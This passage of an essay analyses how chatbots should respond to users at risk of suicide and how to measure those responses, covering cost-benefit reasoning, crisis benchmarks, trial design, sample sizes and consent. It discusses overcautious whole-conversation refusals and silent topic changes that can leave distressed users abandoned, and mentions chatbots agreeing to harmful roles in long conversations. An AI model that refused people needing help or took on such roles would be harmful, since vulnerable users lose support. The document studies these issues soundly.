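The rule also puts every kind of harm and benefit on one scale. With the values above, 80 good answers balance one serious harm, which is hard to accept if the harm is a death and each answer merely saves someone a phone call. If *L* were a million, 200,000 saved phone calls would still balance a death. Making *L* infinite would be no better, because a chatbot would then have to refuse anything with the slightest chance of contributing to a death, including driving directions.

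It is better to start by comparing the deaths that refusing would prevent with the deaths it would cause. Suppose refusing a certain question would prevent five deaths among everyone who asks it but cause three, because some people would miss a warning to go to hospital. Refusing would save two lives on balance, and we can see that without deciding how much convenience matters. If the numbers were reversed, the chatbot should answer. Convenience should decide only when the difference in deaths is close to zero. As with speed limits, people will disagree about how close it has to be.

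A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. An adult who asks a frank question can accept some risk in return for the answer, but a 13-year-old may not understand that there is any risk. This is a reason to give extra weight to harm to children, even when few of the people asking are children.

### Refusing one item or the whole conversation

The rule compares a full answer with a complete refusal, but a chatbot can also withhold one dangerous item and help with everything else. In the first row of the table, refusing everything has a net gain of 1.03 over answering in full. If withholding only the dangerous item prevents 90% of the harm and keeps 80% of the benefit, it prevents 3.6 in harm and loses 0.59 in benefit, for a net gain of about 3.0.

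Refusing works well for questions about suicide methods, because the information could contribute to a death and almost nobody with a good reason for wanting it needs to get it from a chatbot. A novelist can write a moving scene without accurate details, and a researcher has other sources. The chatbot therefore doesn't have to decide whether someone like Adam is really building a character. It can withhold the details either way, help him write about the character's feelings, and ask whether any of the story is about him.

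Refusing the whole conversation is much harder to justify. A frightened person may value the conversation highly and have nobody else awake to talk to, so *B* is large and *q* is small. Because a person who feels rejected may be in more danger than before, *r* could even be negative. If so, refusing fails the test however large *L* is.

The gradual failures in long conversations also mostly involve specific things a chatbot says or agrees to. A chatbot can decline to promise that everything will be fine, to keep a suicide plan secret, or to become someone's only support, and still keep listening. Gemini, for example, could have declined to be a sponsor and helped the father look for a person to do it.

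Refusing can be safer when the conversation itself is doing harm. Someone in a manic state may treat every reply as encouragement, and a teenager may spend hours a day with a chatbot instead of talking to anyone at home. For conversations with signs of self-harm, Cheng and colleagues recommend calming the person, changing the subject, and providing human support as soon as possible, instead of continuing to chat or trying to persuade them. But changing the subject without saying why would be a soft refusal and could leave the person feeling abandoned. It would be better to say openly that this conversation has reached its limit and offer a warm handoff to a crisis counsellor. Zuromski and colleagues point out that developers would first have to decide what happens when no counsellor is free. Until one is, the chatbot should stay in the conversation and keep withholding anything dangerous.

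## How could the effect on users be measured?

The most direct way would be to randomly assign people to different kinds of reply, then find out what they did and how they fared. No one seems to have published such a trial. In most current tests, researchers or an AI play the user and a judge grades the chatbot's replies. These tests can catch dangerous or careless replies, but they can't show whether anyone got help.

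### What the benchmarks score

The simplest tests check whether a reply contains a referral, expresses empathy or asks about the user's safety. Newer benchmarks grade whole conversations. In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays 100 invented users, most of them at some risk of suicide, in conversations of up to 30 turns. A second model judges whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. This second model answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with those about the most serious failures. The first failure it finds in an area determines the chatbot's rating there, and the rating is "best practice" only if it finds none.

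Belli and colleagues designed the test to measure safety, not effectiveness. The judge receives only the text of the conversation, so a chatbot gets no credit for a one-tap call button or for a system that brings in a human. The simulated users can leave when they no longer expect useful information, and many did so in apparent frustration. This is more realistic than a script in which the user carries on politely, but nobody knows whether real people would leave at the same point.

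*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations on a wider range of problems, including domestic violence and substance misuse. Each configuration talked with 200 simulated patients, who revealed their situations gradually over up to 20 turns. An AI judge scored the conversations on 47 items, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100, but scores for exploring the risk, such as by asking how immediate it was, ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. K-Bench can therefore identify chatbots that sound kind but don't ask the questions a clinician would.

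Some of these conversations hit the 20-turn limit before the chatbot got to safety planning or a referral. The scoring leaves out items that a conversation didn't reach, so a chatbot could score very well without telling the user where to get help. Vowels and colleagues checked the simulated patients' language against 50 real conversations, but none of the real users had presented with a risk, so the check is weak evidence that the simulated suicidal patients were realistic.

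In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, clinicians decided what a good reply should contain in each of 718 conversations and how much each element should count. If three elements have weights of 10, 6 and 4, a reply with the first and last scores 14 out of 20, or 70%. When chatbots met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. In most of these cases, the chatbot offered some route to human help, so a test that checked only for a referral would have passed it.

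The median chatbot scored 71.4%, and the clinicians' reference answers scored 98.7%. But an AI first drafted those answers from the scoring criteria, so they were almost certain to score well. The rankings also depend partly on reply length, and someone in crisis might not read a long reply, even if it meets every criterion.

Two chatbots could both score 95 on any of these benchmarks even if 1% of one chatbot's users and 5% of the other's later called a crisis line. More reliable judges wouldn't reveal the difference. K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. This suggests the judge applies the clinicians' standard well, but clinicians can agree on what a good reply looks like and still be wrong about what gets people to call. To test the clinicians' standard, researchers would have to compare scores with what real users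 did.

Zuromski and colleagues found no research that had measured the effect on young people. The studies they reviewed used simulated disclosures, and none had examined whether young users contact the services that chatbots recommend. They propose asking young people which replies they find helpful, building tests around the way teenagers talk, following real users over time, and measuring whether users contact the services they are referred to. A few studies published in 2026 followed real chatbot users, but they didn't compare refusals, referrals and safe completions.

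### Measuring each step after the referral

A study should measure each link of the referral chain separately, because a reply can improve one link without improving the next.

| Link | What to record | What this could miss or miscount |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Taps on the number or link | People who dial the number themselves, and people who tap out of curiosity |
| Call | Calls and texts that reach the service | People who contact a friend or therapist instead |
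| Connection | Whether a counsellor answered, and how soon | Whether the counsellor was any good |
| Help received | The person's own account, and an independent rating of the call if they agree | People who can't or won't describe it |
| Later state | Distress, suicidal thoughts and attempts after a week and after three months | Changes that would have happened anyway, unless there is a comparison group |

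The first two links can give very different results. In Coppersmith and colleagues' ResourceBot study, participants could open a list of crisis resources at any time. They selected a resource to view 199 times, but the daily surveys recorded only three uses of one, including one call to a crisis line. Participants rated those three experiences 0, 4 and 5 out of 5 for helpfulness. Counting clicks would have greatly exaggerated the number of people who got help, and even counting uses would have included someone who found the resource unhelpful.

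Researchers should report each result as a share of everyone assigned to a reply. In an invented example, one reply leads 100 of 1,000 people to call, and 60 get through. Another leads 20 of 1,000 to call, and 18 get through. A higher share of callers get through with the second reply (90% against 60%), but the first connects more than three times as many people.

Calls are only one way of getting help, so a better main outcome would be whether users had contact with any suitable person or service within a week. A study would also measure their distress and suicidal thoughts.

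How people are doing later is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many people improve with time. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a single chatbot session. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and by 7.26 in the control group. Without the control group, the session would have seemed almost four times as effective as it was. The chatbot group's advantage was smaller after a month than after seven days, which is a good reason to follow people up more than once.

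### Outcomes in medicine, law and money

For medical questions, the main outcome could be whether people who needed an emergency department went that night and whether those who needed an appointment got one within the recommended time. The study should also count unnecessary visits, because otherwise a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect result. Doctors who didn't know which reply a person had received could judge from the medical records what care was appropriate.

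*Directional AI Advice* (2026) shows that researchers can track patients' later care. The researchers randomised access to a chatbot in a healthcare setting, then tracked patients' use of outpatient care from October to December 2025, after the experiment had ended. Because they randomised only access to the chatbot, the experiment can't show whether an answer works better than a referral.

For the tenant with the eviction notice, court records could show whether she responded before the deadline and, if not, whether she lost automatically. Meeting the deadline is a useful early outcome because it happens within days, but she could file the form on time and still lose the apartment, so the researchers should also ask where she is living six months later. Housing is the better main outcome for the whole group because tenants who settle with the landlord before any court case would have no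 deadline to meet.

For money questions, the outcome should include gains as well as losses. For credit card debt, a trial could add up the interest, fees and penalties each person paid over six months, and record missed rent, since someone could cut their card interest by paying the card instead of the rent. A few very large losses could distort the average, so the researchers should also report how many people in each group lost more than, say, £500.

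### A trial of reply styles

Suppose researchers want to run a trial with adults who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but aren't in immediate danger. Clinicians would first agree on minimum protections for every participant. The chatbot would never give information about suicide methods, would always give the name and number of a crisis service, and would switch to an emergency response if the danger rose. Few clinicians would accept a group that got only "I can't help with that", so the trial couldn't test outright refusals on these users.

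A study could still compare replies that meet the minimum. One group would get a standard referral. Another would get the same referral and a barrier reduction intervention like Koko's. A third would get a safe completion, which adds practical help with the problem they described and an offer to keep talking. Nepal and colleagues found no chatbot that kept recommending help, asked about safety, was clear about its limits and asked about barriers, so a reply that did all four would be worth testing too.

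All groups should use the same model with different instructions, so that only the reply style differs. Each person should stay in one group throughout, because if someone got a canned referral on Monday and a safe completion on Tuesday, nobody could tell which reply had led them to make a call on Wednesday. Benchmarks would help to remove unsafe versions before the trial and to check during it that each group gets the intended replies.

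The analysis should count every participant in the group they were assigned to, even if they left the conversation early. Suppose the standard referral makes many of the most reluctant users close the app. If the researchers compared only people who stayed to the end, the standard referral would look more effective than it is, because the people least likely to call would be left out. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of the student wellbeing app Flourish, included all participants, however little they had used the app.

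The researchers should also publish their main outcome measure and analysis plan before the trial starts. Otherwise, a company testing its own chatbot could report a rise in clicks and leave out that calls didn't increase.

### How many people it would take

If few people call a crisis line after any reply, a trial needs many participants to detect a difference. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares who make contact in two groups. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

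*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the replies were equally effective, the trial would wrongly find a difference about one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the calculation is

7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

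With 2,300 people per group, the researchers would expect about 23 callers in one group and 46 in the other. If they learn who called only from a follow-up survey, and 41.3% of people answer it, as in the Koko trial, they need about 5,600 people per group.

| Share making contact | Needed per group | Needed per group if 41.3% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 1.5% | 7,700 | 18,800 |
| 1% against 2% | 2,300 | 5,600 |
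| 16% against 20% | 1,400 | 3,500 |

The last row is close to Koko's results when everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used a service, so the 1% figure may be too pessimistic for a trial that counts any crisis service and relies on people's own reports.

A university might struggle to recruit 11,200 people in distress for a two-group trial. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and it would need fewer than 1% of them. The main obstacle for a large company is getting permission and outcome data.

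Even a trial of this size would be too small to compare death rates. If 0.1% of one group and 0.075% of the other died during the study, the researchers would need about 220,000 people per group to detect the difference. If none of 5,600 people died, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,900, so a trial without deaths wouldn't prove that the replies were safe. An independent board should review every death and serious injury during the trial and stop it if one reply seems dangerous.

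### When the people at highest risk don't answer

Recruiting more people makes up for the smaller number of answers, but those who answer may still differ from those who don't. Jaroszewski and colleagues' figures for Koko imply that about 39% of high-risk users answered the follow-up, compared with 44% of other users. That gap is small and could be due to chance. A larger gap could reverse a trial's result, especially if one of the chatbot replies being compared makes high-risk people less willing to answer.

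In a hypothetical trial, two groups each get a different reply. Each group has 2,000 higher-risk people, 1% of whom call a crisis line, and 2,000 lower-risk people, 3% of whom call. The replies work equally well, so 2% of each group call. But the canned referral annoys many higher-risk people, and they ignore the survey.

| | Canned referral | Fuller reply |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk people who answer | 400 | 1,000 |
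| Lower-risk people who answer | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Callers among those who answer | 40 | 46 |
| Calling rate among those who answer | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Calling rate if everyone else counts as not calling | 1.0% | 1.15% |
| True calling rate | 2% | 2% |

Among people who answer, the canned referral looks better because it has driven away those least likely to call. If the researchers assume that everyone who didn't answer also didn't call, the fuller reply looks better. Both results are wrong, and doubling the size of the trial would make the researchers more confident in them without correcting them.

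*Living with AI Companions* (2026) had a similar problem with dropout. Of the 1,182 Character.AI users who answered its first survey, 439 (37.1%) answered the second about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who is likely to return and adjusts the results accordingly. This works best when a factor affects whether people answer but not how they are doing. A trial could create such a factor by randomly offering some participants a larger payment for answering. An outcome that doesn't depend on an answer, such as a contact recorded by the crisis line, is safer still.

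### Crisis-line data, model updates and repeated surveys

Zuromski and colleagues suggest that researchers work with crisis services to find out whether referred users make contact. A text line could give each group in a trial its own keyword and count the texts that begin with each one, without learning who was in the trial. This would miss people who phoned or contacted someone else, and one person texting five times might count as five people. But it would work even if nobody answered a survey. Crisis counsellors could also ask everyone who contacts them whether a chatbot suggested it.

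Chatbot companies know how many users saw a referral and could record how many tapped it, but Zuromski and colleagues note that outside researchers can't get these figures. The counts required by SB 243 will include only how many referrals were shown, not how many were tapped.

Researchers could also measure the effect of a model update if companies released it in some places before others. Suppose crisis-line contacts per 100,000 users rise from 100 to 130 in places that get the update and from 100 to 110 in places still waiting for it. The extra rise of 20 is an estimate of the update's effect. It is reliable only if contacts would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, so companies should choose at random which places get the update first. An update may also change the model's tone, accuracy and memory, which makes it hard to tell whether changes to its referrals caused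 the result.

*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 reviews of the Character AI app to the version in use when each was written. Ratings varied between versions, and some releases drew stronger criticism. The same method could link updates to calls or hospital visits. That would be much more informative, because people who review an app may differ from those in trouble, and a bad review doesn't show that anyone's health got worse.

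Repeated short surveys could show what happens between a conversation and a call. Zuromski and colleagues describe a possible study of teenagers who have been hospitalized for suicidal thoughts. Several times a day, the teenagers would report their mood, any suicidal thoughts, and whether they had turned to a parent, a therapist or a chatbot. They could use a chatbot on the researchers' own interface, which would save every conversation and its time. Alternatively, they could download transcripts from their own accounts. The researchers' interface would give more complete records, but people may behave differently on an unfamiliar interface.

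For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 766 adults shared 187,093 conversations and completed a depression questionnaire. ChatGPT suggested professional help at almost the same rate to people with at least moderate symptoms (16.9%) as to people with fewer (16.0%), although the first group sought support more often. Researchers could not have established this about real users from a simulation. But the participants answered the questionnaire only once, so we can't tell whether anyone got better or worse after a conversation.

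Repeated surveys would show the order of events, but not necessarily the cause. Someone who feels worse an hour after talking to a chatbot may have opened it because their night was already going badly. Randomly assigning the people surveyed to different reply styles would largely solve this problem. Answering surveys may itself lead people to seek help, so every group should get the same ones.

### Consent, privacy and the duty to intervene

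Asking for consent in the middle of a crisis makes a frightened person deal with a form before getting help. Koko avoided this by relying on its terms of service, which allowed it to share users' posts for research. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that how much users should know about such experiments remains an open question. Van der Burgt and colleagues asked for informed consent before the Dutch trial, which is more respectful but leaves out everyone who declines. A chatbot company could ask earlier, when a user is calm, explain that replies to people in distress may vary, and make it easy to withdraw.

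Teenagers are harder to include in a trial than adults. Requiring a parent's permission would exclude many who hide their chatbot use from their parents, and they may have the fewest people to turn to. Dropping the requirement would leave teenagers to weigh the risks alone. An ethics committee might allow a study without parental permission if each teenager had an independent adult to advise them, but a trial should probably start with adults.

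Privacy can conflict with measurement. The Dutch trial protected its participants by storing no names or IP addresses, but this ruled out later follow-up. Using separate keywords for each group would avoid most of this conflict, because researchers would need only totals. Linking a person's transcripts to medical or court records would give more detail, but a leak could expose their illness, debt and suicidal thoughts together. Researchers should ask for separate permission for each link and delete identifying details once they have matched the records.

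The hardest decision is how to respond when a participant reports an intention to die that night. Researchers who read the answer the next morning would have failed that person, so a study with frequent surveys needs someone on duty at all hours. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, people with at least moderate depressive symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Software alone couldn't replace the person on duty. About two thirds of the people flagged by the best model for detecting such symptoms from language didn't have them, and the model missed about half of those who did. Direct questions about suicidal intent would probably work better, but some people won't answer them honestly if they fear a visit from the police.

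Vowels and colleagues warn that giving chatbots more power to intervene would raise questions about false alarms, confidentiality and when to act against a person's wishes, and a trial would face the same questions. The researchers should tell participants in advance which answers would lead to a call from a clinician and when the researchers would contact emergency services without their permission. They should apply the same rules to every group and count each intervention as an outcome. A clinician's call may help far more than any chatbot reply, so if one group gets more calls, any better results in that group could come from the clinicians.
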